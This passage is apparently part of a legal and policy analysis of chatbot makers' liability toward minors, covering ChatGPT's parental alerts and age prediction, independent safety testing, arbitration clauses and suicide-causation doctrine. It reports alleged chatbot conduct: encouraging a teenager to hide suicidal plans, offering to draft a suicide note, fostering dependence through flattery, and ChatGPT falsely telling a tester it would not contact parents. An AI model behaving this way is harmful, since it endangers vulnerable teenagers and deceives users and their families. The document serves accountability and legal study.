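2. The parent chooses the settings. Restrictions on sensitive content are on from the start, while quiet hours, when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, are off until the parent schedules them. The parent can also switch off memory, one of the features the Raines blame.
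3. If a conversation raises concerns about self-harm or disordered eating, trained reviewers evaluate them before OpenAI contacts the parent.
4. If the reviewers find a serious concern, the parent receives an email, a text or a push notification that briefly describes it. OpenAI does not include any of the conversation and will not supply a transcript afterwards.
5. Either side can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does so, OpenAI notifies the parent, and the alerts stop.

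In July 2026 OpenAI began alerting parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to an update to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025). The company cautions that its alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns.

Age estimation is meant to catch teenagers who sign up as adults. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the company's system uses how long the account has existed, when the user is active, how use changes over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of conversation. An adult whom the system misclassifies as a teenager can prove their age with a selfie through Persona, an identity-verification service.

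If ChatGPT mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult and the teenager's account is linked to a parent's, it notifies the parent before removing the protections, but the parent cannot correct the error. Only the teenager can complete the age check, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, and a teenager who wants an adult account has little reason to complete it.

Rival companies have mostly let parents decide whether a child may use the chatbot. According to Driscoll and colleagues, as of early 2026 Google's Family Link let parents switch Gemini on or off, Microsoft's Family Safety let them block Copilot, and Apple's Screen Time let them block the ChatGPT extension. Amazon's Alexa+ Kids also let parents monitor content and set time limits. The power to block a chatbot is more like a doctor's power to withhold a drug than an alert is, but it does not help a parent with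 a conversation once the child has access. In January, Common Sense Media (2026) found that xAI's Grok did not adequately identify users under 18.

### Do families use the controls, and do they work?

An alert can reach a parent only if the family has linked its accounts, and OpenAI does not appear to have published how many have. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* is pessimistic, based mainly on experience with social media, where it says parental controls do not help most families because people do not understand or adopt them.

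Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to OpenAI figures reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or left within five minutes. Many might have left anyway, so this does not show how much the reminders help. The average is also a poor guide to the risk for unusually heavy users such as Adam.

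The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the most detailed independent test and, on 7 October 2026, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the August launch. They found that ChatGPT generally refused to facilitate self-harm or take part in sexual roleplay, but the parental alerts did much worse.

To find out what triggers an alert, the testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and wrote as one of four invented teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No alert arrived, even though the testers explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in every conversation.

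Alerts did arrive for two accounts that testers had used for weeks. Before the launch, one account produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, the other account produced two, each within an hour of the testing on that topic. Neither of these later alerts gave the time of the conversation, and no more followed, although the testers kept raising the same subjects. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. If so, ChatGPT may send no alert the first time a teenager who has used it only for homework mentions suicide.

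Fried (2026) reported in *Not safe for kids* that, according to OpenAI, much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking. OpenAI told the institute that alerts become available about three hours after an account is linked. The institute answered that some accounts had been linked for longer than that, but it does not say how many, so its result for new accounts may rest on only a few fair trials. Four alerts on two accounts are also weak evidence for a theory about what triggers them.

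But the linking delay does not explain an alert that came three days late. When the institute tested mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Those apps are much smaller services, which makes a quick call easier, but a family could cite them as evidence that a safer design is feasible.

The testers found gaps in the other controls too. Quiet hours worked unless the teenager changed the device's time zone. Several accounts registered to 19-year-olds stayed in the adult version for seven days and about 1,000 prompts, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI told Axios that it deliberately waits for several signals and can take up to two weeks, with some added protection in the meantime. The test was therefore too short to show that age estimation would have failed, but two weeks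 is a long time to leave a 13-year-old without the full protections or any alerts.

A parent can also find out because the teenager speaks up. The institute ran 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource, once before the launch and once after it:

| What ChatGPT's reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
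| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT directed teenagers to adults more often but gave them fewer hotlines. The new teen settings may not be the cause, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The company also says its own larger dataset shows hotlines appearing more often for users under 18. ChatGPT told one supposed 16-year-old that it would not contact the parents, although the account was linked to a parent and alerts were on. If OpenAI had then sent an alert, the teenager would have had good reason to feel deceived.

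In its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute says it takes money from industry, including makers of products it rates, but keeps complete editorial independence. It showed OpenAI a draft and made some corrections. It did not calculate how closely its testers agreed with one another, so small differences in the table are unreliable.

Real teenagers may be harder to help than the invented ones, who stated their distress openly. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) gave six models the same five signs of distress, either in one message or scattered through an everyday conversation. Support workers set the standard for a good reply. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three other models met it in 26 to 59 per cent of conversations when the signs came together, but in only 3 to 6 per cent when they were scattered.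 Two of Anthropic's Claude models met it in 59 to 87 per cent of conversations with scattered signs, so other developers could probably do much better. The study tested replies rather than alerts to parents, but an alert system also has to recognise distress to report it.

### What parents want from moderation

Driscoll and colleagues interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 about 12 short exchanges between a child and a chatbot. A language model wrote the exchanges, and four parents helped the researchers choose realistic ones. In one exchange, a child asks whether it is all right to climb on the roof to see the stars better.

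Most of the parents wanted to be told immediately, such as by text message, when their child asked about something sensitive or worrying. They also wanted the chatbot to find out what a child meant by an unclear question, explain its refusals and send the child to a person when necessary. Their wishes depended on the child's age and their parenting style, so the researchers recommend controls that each family can adjust.

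OpenAI's alerts are much narrower. They cover a few grave dangers, so a parent would not be alerted about the roof. But we can't tell from 24 parents' reactions to invented exchanges how common these wishes are, or whether parents would keep reading alerts after many harmless ones. Frequent alerts would also expose far more of a teenager's private life.

### What OpenAI told parents about safety

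A week after the institute published its rating, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states claim that OpenAI misled parents and others about safety. As evidence, they cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app, and they argue that users can easily get around some of its guardrails.

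The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent or adequate age checks. No court has tested these allegations. They resemble earlier claims against Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion and limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, as Geo News reported.

A family that sues over a missing warning has to show what it would have done with better information, but a state that sues over deceptive claims can usually seek penalties without proving how any particular parent reacted. If the eight states win, families could still benefit, because a parent who hears that a product is safe for a 13-year-old has less reason to supervise its use. The mother in the furniture polish case left the bottle within reach because nobody had made the danger clear to her.

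OpenAI could cite its warning to parents that its alerts may miss things, but that warning is on a help page, while the August announcement promised "stronger protections, on by default". K.G.M.'s family had not read the companies' documents, but Judge Kuhl refused to end the case for that reason alone, and a judge might take a similar view of parents who had not read a help page.

### Objections to relying on parents

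Teenagers have an interest in privacy, and some write to a chatbot because they cannot face telling a parent. As a compromise, OpenAI tells the parent what kind of danger it has found but withholds the conversation. Closer surveillance might protect some teenagers but drive others away from the chatbot. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) warns that teenagers may turn to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge. The advocacy group infers this from the popularity of romantic and sexual companion apps. Nobody seems to have measured how many teenagers switch because of parental controls.

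Some children live in unsafe homes. One of the institute's invented teenagers was a 14-year-old with an abusive father, who in a real case might be the person alerted. OpenAI lets adults choose a trusted contact for such emergencies, but people under 18 cannot use the feature, and OpenAI's instructions for parents do not mention another recipient for a child in this position. Such a child can get some protection by unlinking their account from the parent's, although the parent learns of it. A suicidal teenager with caring parents can also turn off the alerts this way.

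Other parents lack the time or the skill. In OpenAI's announcement, Racquel Gibson, a mathematics teacher in Miami, says that not every student has someone at home to help with homework. ChatGPT for Teens is partly for those students, but their parents are probably also the least likely to link an account or see an alert in time. If a court excused OpenAI because it had offered controls, these students would bear most of the risk.

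But a parent can sit with a frightened child or drive one to hospital, which nobody at OpenAI can do. Tom Siegel, who heads the institute and considers ChatGPT unsafe for children, still told Axios that parents need to talk to their teenagers about AI and find them other support. "We just can't outsource taking care of our kids to a tech product," he said. His institute wants OpenAI to include the time and more detail in every alert. It also wants the company to require a linked parent or find another way to get help to teenagers without one.

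Its concern for teenagers without a linked parent has a counterpart in California law. Under *Webb*, the asbestos case, a supplier that leaves a warning to someone else must actually and reasonably rely on that person to pass it on. If a court extended that test to parents, OpenAI might reasonably rely on a parent who had linked an account and would receive a prompt alert. If a teenager had no linked parent, OpenAI would have nobody to rely on and could see this in its own records.

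## Can a child be at fault, or be bound by terms of use?

A company that cannot rely on a parent may instead argue that the child was careless, which would reduce the damages, or that the child accepted terms of use that forbade the conversation or sent any dispute to a private arbitrator. American law uses a different test of capacity for each argument. In many states a child can be negligent from the age of five, and the law expects more care as the child grows. A child can cancel most contracts until 18, and this power does not shrink with age. A jury could therefore find a 17-year-old partly at fault for an injury even though he had lawfully cancelled the terms of use.

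### The age at which a child can be negligent

A four-year-old boy in Utah threw a rubber toy at his babysitter and blinded her in one eye. She sued the boy and his parents. According to the American Law Institute, the trial court ruled for the parents but left open whether the boy was negligent. In *Nielsen v. Bell* (2016), the Utah Supreme Court reversed that part of the ruling and held that no child under five can be negligent, because children so young have little ability to foresee harm or control their impulses. The Volokh Conspiracy noted that the court applies the same standard to children who sue and children who are sued. A company therefore could not argue that an injured four-year-old in Utah was negligent.

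The boy's lawyers had first asked for an older rule, known as the Illinois rule or the rule of sevens. It holds that a child under seven cannot be negligent. From seven to 14, the law presumes that a child is incapable of negligence unless the other side proves otherwise. From 14, it presumes that the child is capable unless the child proves otherwise.

Utah instead followed section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Physical and Emotional Harm*. Section 10 exempts children under five and compares every older child with a reasonably careful person of the same age, intelligence and experience. The exception is dangerous activities characteristic of adults, such as driving, in which a child must be as careful as an adult. Most states have some minimum age, but courts have chosen four, five, six or seven, according to the opinion published by FindLaw.

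California courts also treat children under five as incapable of negligence. For older children, the standard in the state's jury instruction No. 402 is a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence, knowledge and experience. Jurors may also hear the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 412. Duty of Care Owed Children* (2025), which requires adults to be "more careful when dealing with children than with other adults". The Raines could use this instruction to argue that OpenAI needed to take more care when offering ChatGPT to teenagers than to adults.

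Other states word the child's standard slightly differently. The Illinois instruction, in Justia's *10.05. Ordinary Care-Minor-Definition*, refers to "mental capacity" rather than intelligence and leaves jurors to decide how a careful child would have acted. New Mexico uses nearly the same words, but under NMOneSource's *13-1605. Ordinary care of minor*, judges are to give the instruction only for children aged seven or older.

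A chatbot company would have trouble using the exception for adult activities. It would have to argue that talking to its product is dangerous and that mostly adults do it. OpenAI could hardly make that argument while offering a version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

### The same question at 6, 13 and 17

Suppose a child asks a chatbot whether it is all right to climb onto the roof to see the stars. The chatbot calls it a lovely idea and recommends shoes with a good grip. The child climbs out, falls and breaks a leg. The family sues, and the company argues that the child was careless.

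| Can the child be negligent? | Aged 6 | Aged 13 | Aged 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of sevens | No | Only if the company proves that this child was capable of it | Yes, unless the family proves that this child was incapable of it |
| Section 10 and California | Yes, if a careful six-year-old would have stayed inside | Yes, if a careful 13-year-old would have stayed inside | Yes, if a careful 17-year-old would have stayed inside |

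The choice of rule matters most for the six-year-old. A jury could assign her a share of the fault under section 10, but probably would not, because a careful six-year-old may well do what a confident, friendly voice approves. The 13-year-old knows that people fall off roofs, but he asked before he climbed, as careful children do. The 17-year-old understands the danger about as well as an adult does, so a jury could assign her a substantial share. The chatbot's answer would still count in her favour as part of the circumstances in which she decided to climb.

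### When the danger is persuasion or attachment

Now suppose the case involves no climbing. For three months, the chatbot tells the same three children that it understands them better than their parents do. They stop confiding in anyone else, and all three become seriously depressed.

Limited foresight and impulse control, the Utah court's two concerns, explain fairly well why small children throw toys or play with lighters, but they explain less about attachment. A 17-year-old may know that a chatbot is software and tends to flatter people, and still come to depend on it. The roof's height did not depend on what the chatbot wrote, but months of flattering messages can change the judgment that the teenager needs to recognise the danger. There may also be no single careless moment. A jury can consider whether a careful 17-year-old would have climbed out of the window, but it would find it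 much harder to say after which message she would have closed the app.

The legal test can account for some of this. Jurors consider what a careful child would have done in similar circumstances, and those circumstances include everything the chatbot wrote. Because the Illinois test refers to mental capacity, jurors there could also consider a condition such as autism.

The experience part of the test is harder to apply to chatbots. A child who has used a lighter before usually knows more about fire and should be more careful with it. A child who has exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot may know more about how it works but also be more attached to it. The company could cite those messages as proof that the child understood the product, and the family could cite them as the cause of the injury.

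In his dissent in the Utah Supreme Court case *Nielsen ex rel. C.N. v. Wade ex rel. B.B.* (2016), Justice Lee suggested an approach that might suit chatbots better. He accepted that some minimum age was necessary but tied a child's capacity to the particular activity. Lee wanted to keep open the possibility that some children under five could be negligent, but the same reasoning could protect older children. A 13-year-old might be capable of negligence on a roof but not with a product designed to keep him talking.

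### Two product cases involving teenagers

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in K.G.M.'s suit over social media addiction and awarded her $3 million before any punitive damages (Fortune, 2026). The jurors assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube, and ten of them sided with her on every question, according to Good Morning America.

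The jurors could not assign K.G.M. or her mother a share of responsibility, because the *Verdict Form* on damages listed only Meta and YouTube and required their percentages to add up to 100. The verdict therefore does not show that the jurors considered K.G.M. blameless. But they had to decide whether each company's negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, so a juror who thought K.G.M. alone was responsible could have answered no. On the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, they also found that the company knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way.

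Defendants may have tactical reasons not to blame a child. Advocate Magazine's *Products-liability cases involving children* warns that doing so when a product has a clear defect may anger jurors instead of persuading them to divide the fault. The magazine is for lawyers who represent injured people, so it has an interest in discouraging the tactic, but the warning is plausible. A company that blamed a dead 16-year-old in front of his parents would run a considerable risk of angering the jury.

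The other case, *Lemmon v. Snap*, involved a 17-year-old in Wisconsin who drove at up to 123 miles an hour in 2017. One of his passengers opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed, and all three people in the car died in the crash. The parents of the two passengers sued over the filter's design, and in 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let the suit continue. It did not decide how to divide the fault. A jury dividing it would normally compare the driver with a careful adult, because driving is the standard example of an adult activity. A 17-year-old who only talked to a chatbot would be judged by the more lenient standard for children.

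### Cancelling the terms of use

In California a minor can make most contracts but can also cancel ("disaffirm") them before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the minor dies within that period, the heirs or the estate may cancel instead, so the Raines could cancel whatever terms Adam accepted. No special wording is needed. In a case against the gaming platform Roblox, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2026) accepted that filing a lawsuit can show an intention to cancel. But a minor cannot keep the benefits of a contract and cancel only the obligations.

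A chatbot's terms of use may contain several clauses that a company would like to enforce against a child:

- Parental consent. If a child signed up without permission and later cancels the terms, the company cannot claim damages for breach of this clause. The clause also does not prove that a parent agreed, particularly if the company never checked.
- Forbidden topics. After cancelling, the child no longer has a contractual duty to avoid these topics, so the company cannot defeat the claim merely by showing that the child broke a promise.
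- Limits on liability. A Texas mother, A.F. (2025), in *Testimony of A.F*, told a Senate subcommittee that Character.AI's terms limited its liability to her son to $100. A child who cancels the terms should not have to accept such a limit.
- Arbitration. This clause replaces the judge and jury with a private arbitrator. Cancelling the contract should remove it too, but courts often let the arbitrator decide whether the child has effectively cancelled.

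Leaving that decision to the arbitrator looks circular. The practice comes from federal arbitration law, which treats an agreement about who decides disputes as separate from the rest of the contract. Many terms of use contain such an agreement, called a delegation clause, and a court will usually enforce it unless the claimant challenges that clause specifically.

### The arbitration dispute in the Character.AI cases

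Two mothers, A.F. and A.R., sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a Texas federal court in December 2024. A.F.'s autistic son, J.F., was 17 and A.R.'s daughter, B.R., was 11. A.F. alleges that Character Technologies' chatbots encouraged her son to harm himself and turned him against his parents.

In March 2025 the company asked the court to send the claims to arbitration. Its motion, which A.F. attached to her testimony, describes how each child signed up. J.F. ticked a box accepting the terms in July 2023, when, according to his mother, he was 15. B.R. joined in August 2024 by pressing a button next to a notice about the terms.

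Character.AI argued that a child's contract exists until somebody cancels it, so both children had agreed to arbitrate. Other courts have accepted similar reasoning, including the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, which found in 2025 that two children had made valid arbitration agreements with the game companies Epic and Sony. Character.AI's terms also contained a delegation clause, which left "all issues" to the arbitrator, including whether the agreement was enforceable. The mothers had cancelled every agreement their children might have made but had not singled out this clause. The company argued that only an arbitrator could therefore decide whether the cancellations were effective.

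The company also argued that the children had not really cancelled, because they wanted to keep using the app. Someone had accessed B.R.'s account on 31 December 2024, about three weeks after the suit began. For J.F., the company relied on the mothers' own complaint, in which they alleged that he would return to Character.AI "the first chance he gets". The company added in a footnote that it would make no difference even if the children were addicted.

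Under this argument, an alleged symptom of J.F.'s injury became a reason to hold him to the contract. The argument was also weaker for him than for B.R., because wanting to use a product is not the same as using it. But a court that considers only whether a child kept using the app may penalise the children who find it hardest to stop.

Google and the founders argued that the parents also had to arbitrate, although the parents had never signed the terms (MLex, *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues*, 2025). The parents answered that Character.AI had "buried" the clause and could not enforce it against children, but they agreed to let an arbitrator decide, saying the defendants' strategy had left them no practical choice (MLex, *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue*, 2025). A.F. testified that the company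 had threatened years of appeals if they refused, then would not take part once she filed for arbitration.

By October, one of the families had obtained a partial award (Mealey's, *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay*, 2025). A magistrate judge then let one child's claims go ahead in court after hearing that the arbitrator had found them outside the arbitration clause (Mealey's, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit*, 2025). That finding concerns which claims the clause covers, so it may not have settled whether a child can cancel the clause.

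Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several families' suits. No court appears to have ruled on the $100 limit, but the clause delayed a decision on the merits of that child's claims by about seven months.

### When a parent's agreement binds the child

In the Central District of California case, a family named Garcia, unconnected with Megan Garcia, sued Roblox, alleging that it had collected data from their daughter, R.G. The court held that R.G. had not effectively cancelled the terms because she used her account for almost five months after the suit began. It also held that her parents' agreement bound her. They had downloaded the app, helped her set up her account, supervised her use and later opened their own accounts. The court sent the whole dispute to arbitration,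 though R.G. may seek permission to add claims about any later use.

Another father kept his case against Roblox in court. Damien Uhl had let his daughter open an account with his email address, and the account was used to make more than 160 purchases of the platform's currency. He withdrew his permission in June 2022 after finding messages to her from an adult posing as a young girl. In *Order Denying Defendant Roblox Corporation's Renewed Motion to Compel Plaintiff Damien Uhl* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California found that Roblox had not proved that Uhl made any of the purchases himself or that his daughter had acted as his agent, and that letting a child use a product was not the same as accepting its terms.

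Later rulings broadly fit this distinction. In May 2026 a federal court in northern California held six children to an arbitration clause their parents had accepted from Roku, a maker of streaming devices (National Law Review, *Click, Agree, and Your Kids Are Bound*, 2026). In July a Texas federal court held that parents could bind their children to arbitration with a fencing association (Volker, *Arbitration in the Fifth*, 2026). But where a child had accepted an app's terms and then cancelled them, another Texas federal court held that no valid agreement remained to bind anyone else, according to Haynes Boone (2025).

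These rulings give parents a reason not to use safety controls. A parent who links an account to get OpenAI's alerts has normally accepted the company's terms, and OpenAI could cite the Garcia ruling to argue that the parent has bound the teenager to arbitrate. A parent who never looked at ChatGPT would be in a better position to go to court. A legislature could remove this problem by providing that linking an account does not waive any of the child's rights.

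Small differences in wording can also determine whether a judge or an arbitrator hears the case. In a suit against the game company Moon Active, a minor sent a letter cancelling "all contracts", and a federal judge in California left the arbitrator to decide whether the cancellation worked. The judge distinguished a 2024 California appeal in which the minor had cancelled "any" contract. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (2025) concludes that a minor who wants a judge to decide must specifically cancel the delegation clause. Few teenagers would know to do that without a lawyer.

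Companies can lose the right to arbitrate too. In September 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit ruled that Roblox had waived arbitration in a proposed class action by litigating for nearly a year and seeking dismissal on the merits before asking to arbitrate (California Courts Newsroom's *9th Circuit says Roblox waived arbitration by litigating first* (2026)). A chatbot company that begins with First Amendment or Section 230 arguments may lose the right in the same way.

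### Why a cancelled clause can still be evidence

Cancelling a contract ends the child's obligations under it, but the company still published its rules, and the child may have seen them. A "No diving" sign at a swimming pool is not a contract, but if a swimmer dives and is hurt, a jury may consider the sign when deciding whether the owner allowed diving and whether the swimmer was careful. A chatbot company could likewise offer its terms as evidence that it had not authorised a conversation about self-harm, which may support a defence of misuse.

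The strength of that evidence depends on whether the child read the rule and could understand it. A ban in a linked document is weak evidence that a 13-year-old was careless if they pressed "Continue" without opening the link. It also depends on how the chatbot responded when the child broke the rule. The pool's owner could hardly rely on the sign if a lifeguard had cheered the swimmer on, and a company would have a similar problem if its chatbot carried on a forbidden conversation for months.

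Families can use the same clause against the company. By forbidding users to discuss self-harm, a company shows that it expected some of them to try. A jury could then ask what else the company did to protect those users.

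## When does the user's own act reduce or end the developer's liability?

Even when a user was capable of fault, the user's own act may have no effect on the family's damages, reduce them or defeat the whole claim, depending on the legal rule that applies. OpenAI relied on several of these rules in its answer to the Raines' complaint on 25 November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. OpenAI added that any cause the court did find was wholly or partly Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Says Boy’s Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*.

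### Five arguments and the family's replies

OpenAI's answer to the Raine family's complaint contains both denials, which leave the family to prove its case, and affirmative defences, which OpenAI must prove. Carrier Management and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* describe OpenAI's five main arguments. The replies to those arguments come from the complaint and from the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson.

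| OpenAI's argument | Its role in law | The family's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT | Denies causation | ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his parents and gave him a "pep talk" in his last hours |
| ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times | Denies carelessness and failure to warn | OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market and twice rewrote its instructions to keep the model in such conversations |
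| He misused ChatGPT | Affirmative defence of misuse or comparative fault | He used it "in the very way it was programmed to act" |
| He lacked parental permission, discussed self-harm and bypassed safeguards, all against the terms of use | Affirmative defence based on contract, and evidence of misuse | The same, and the safeguards were easy to bypass |
| People he asked for help ignored him | Blames others for some or all of the loss | OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else" |

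Adam's history does not by itself free OpenAI from liability. In California, a defendant's conduct must be a substantial factor in the harm but need not be the only one, and a defendant cannot escape liability because the victim was unusually vulnerable. The Raines still have to prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor, and OpenAI can use Adam's history to argue that he would have died anyway.

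The 100 referrals are hard to assess without knowing how many messages he sent. The Raines say he was sending more than 300 a day by April, so 100 referrals would equal about a third of one day's messages. The full logs would show how often ChatGPT referred him elsewhere and what it wrote next. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI accused the family of quoting selectively and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed.

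OpenAI also cited a clause under which users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output "as a sole source of truth or factual information", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That clause might matter in a case about wrong medical advice, but the Raines complain mainly of encouragement and dependence. Adam was a minor, so his estate can probably cancel the terms in any case.

The evidence that others ignored Adam comes from what he told ChatGPT. A jury may believe him, but it will also have to consider the allegation that ChatGPT encouraged him to hide his plans.

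### Misuse that the maker could foresee

In California, misuse is a complete defence only if the maker proves that the misuse was too extraordinary to be reasonably foreseeable and was therefore the sole cause of the harm. Without this limit, a company could avoid designing for a common misuse by forbidding it in the instructions. The Virginia court expected the maker of furniture polish to plan for toddlers drinking it, even though that was not its intended use.

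OpenAI will have difficulty arguing that conversations about self-harm were unforeseeable, because it had given its models instructions for them since 2022 and its terms forbade them. The argument that the user bypassed safeguards is stronger, because deliberately defeating a safety device goes beyond careless use. But if a 16-year-old could easily bypass the safeguards, OpenAI should probably have expected it, and that ease is also evidence that the safeguards were badly designed.

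A maker that fails to prove unforeseeable misuse can still ask the jury to reduce the damages because the user was careless.

### Comparing a careless user with a defective product

*Daly v. General Motors* (1978) allows California juries to reduce damages for the user's own fault in a strict liability case. Kirk Daly was driving an Opel on a Los Angeles freeway in 1970 when it struck a metal divider and spun. The driver's door flew open, and he fell from the car and died. His family blamed the design of the door latch. The defendants introduced evidence that he had been drinking, had not fastened his seat belt and had not locked the door.

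Lawyers objected that a jury could not compare Daly's carelessness with a defect for which the maker was liable even if it had been careful. The Supreme Court of California thought juries could make the comparison, and that a fair result mattered more than keeping the legal categories separate. Daly's family would still not have to prove that anyone at General Motors was careless, but it would bear the part of the loss that was due to his own carelessness.

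The majority also considered whether manufacturers would spend less on safety if users shared the cost. It doubted they would, since a manufacturer cannot know in advance that the people its product injures will have been careless. Justice Mosk dissented because he thought the majority was bringing negligence back into a doctrine the court had created to avoid it.

Before *Daly*, a user's ordinary carelessness did not reduce a strict liability award in California, but a user who knew of a defect and unreasonably accepted the danger recovered nothing. Since *Daly*, both kinds of user can recover a reduced amount. A jury could therefore award the Raines damages even if it blamed Adam substantially.

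But Daly was careless in a familiar way. Most people know they should fasten a seat belt, and it takes a second. It is less clear what a jury should count as carelessness in a suicidal person, or whether it should weigh an intentional act against the defendant's responsibility at all, as it would a forgotten seat belt. Older courts avoided these questions by treating suicide as ending the defendant's responsibility.

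### The rule that suicide breaks the chain of causation

In the 1920s a taxi struck and severely injured Harvey Arsnow in Washington State. His suit against the taxi company ended in a mistrial, and he died by suicide soon after. His widow argued that the injuries had led to his death. The state's Supreme Court rejected her claim in 1930 because Arsnow had understood what he was doing, which made his act a superseding cause.

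The traditional rule has three main exceptions:

- The defendant's conduct caused a mental condition that left the person delirious or unable to control the impulse. Arsnow's widow could not prove this. In 1961 the same court let another family use medical testimony to try.
- The defendant had a special relationship with the person that included a duty to protect them, as a hospital or a jail does.
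- The defendant intended to cause severe distress, and the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. A California appeal court recognised this exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960).

In *Tate*, the court kept the ordinary rule for negligence. The Ninth Circuit applied that California rule in *Corales v. Bennett* (2009) to the suicide of a 14-year-old whose vice principal had threatened to punish him for leaving school to join a protest. His family lost partly because they had not shown that he acted on an uncontrollable impulse. OpenAI can cite that decision in *Raine*, and months of messages about Adam's plans would make an uncontrollable impulse difficult to prove.

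### A role-playing game and an online shop

In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), a mother sued the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons after her son, a devoted player, killed himself. She alleged that he had become so absorbed in the game that he lost control of his mind, and that TSR should have warned of its effect on mentally fragile players. The Sixth Circuit, applying Kentucky law, ruled for TSR without a trial. TSR could not check the mental health of everyone who bought the game, and the judges thought the only sure way to keep it from fragile players was not to sell it. They treated the suicide as an independent act that TSR had no reason to foresee.

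The families in *Scott v. Amazon* alleged that the seller knew much more. In 2020 and 2021, four people aged 17 to 27 took their own lives with an industrial chemical they had bought on Amazon's website. Their families allege that the chemical had no household use, that parents began telling Amazon about such deaths in 2018, and that Amazon deleted reviews in which bereaved relatives described them. When people looked at the chemical, Amazon's recommendation system allegedly also showed them other products that would help them use it for suicide. After the FDA wrote to Amazon and one supplier in March 2021, that supplier stopped selling the chemical, but Amazon allegedly continued to sell other brands.

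In *Ruth Scott v. Amazon.com* (2024), a Washington appeal court dismissed the claims, holding that sellers need not protect buyers from intentional misuse and that suicide broke the chain of causation. The law firm Dechert (2024) compared the ruling with a federal judge's earlier rejection of a similar case, which rested partly on the fact that the buyers had wanted the product because they knew it was dangerous. On that view, a better warning could not have prevented the deaths because it would only have told the buyers what they already knew.

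The Washington Supreme Court unanimously reversed on 19 February 2026. Justice Whitener (2026) held in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc* that suicide is not automatically a superseding cause and that a jury should decide whether Amazon could have foreseen it. She distinguished the Arsnow case, in which the taxi company had no reason to expect a suicide, from a 1971 case in which a hospital knew of a patient's risk before its alleged carelessness. Such knowledge "creates a duty to safeguard the plaintiff", and the families alleged that Amazon had similar knowledge.

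The court was deciding only whether the suits could continue, and Whitener left Amazon free to argue misuse later. She also did not overrule the old decisions, though Justice Mungia would have. He argued that the rule comes from a time when any fault by an injured person defeated the whole claim, and that it stopped making sense when Washington's legislature replaced that system with comparative fault in 1973. He also denied that suicide is voluntary in the legal sense. Courts do not treat a confession as voluntary if someone gave it to stop unbearable pain, and he thought people in suicidal despair were under similar pressure.

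Mungia would still let a jury reduce the damages for the dead person's fault, but it is hard to see what that fault would be if the act was not voluntary. Justice Gordon McCloud agreed with much of his opinion but did not want to replace one rule for all suicides with another. She would let juries decide in each case whether the act was voluntary.

The main difference between *Watters* and *Scott*, which come from different states, is what the seller knew. A chatbot company may know more than either seller. TSR never heard from its players, and Amazon's alleged knowledge was mostly about its customers in general, whereas OpenAI received every message Adam wrote. The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged 377 of those messages for self-harm. Mathias Habib's family may find *Watters* harder to distinguish, to the extent that his conversations stayed on philosophy and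 contained no clear sign of danger.

Amazon's recommendations also made its role more active. Justice González, who wrote separately, saw no difference between recommending the products together online and putting them together on a shelf. He thought a jury could find such conduct reckless or even intentional. The Raines similarly allege that ChatGPT offered to draft a suicide note, which goes beyond failing to notice that their son was in danger.

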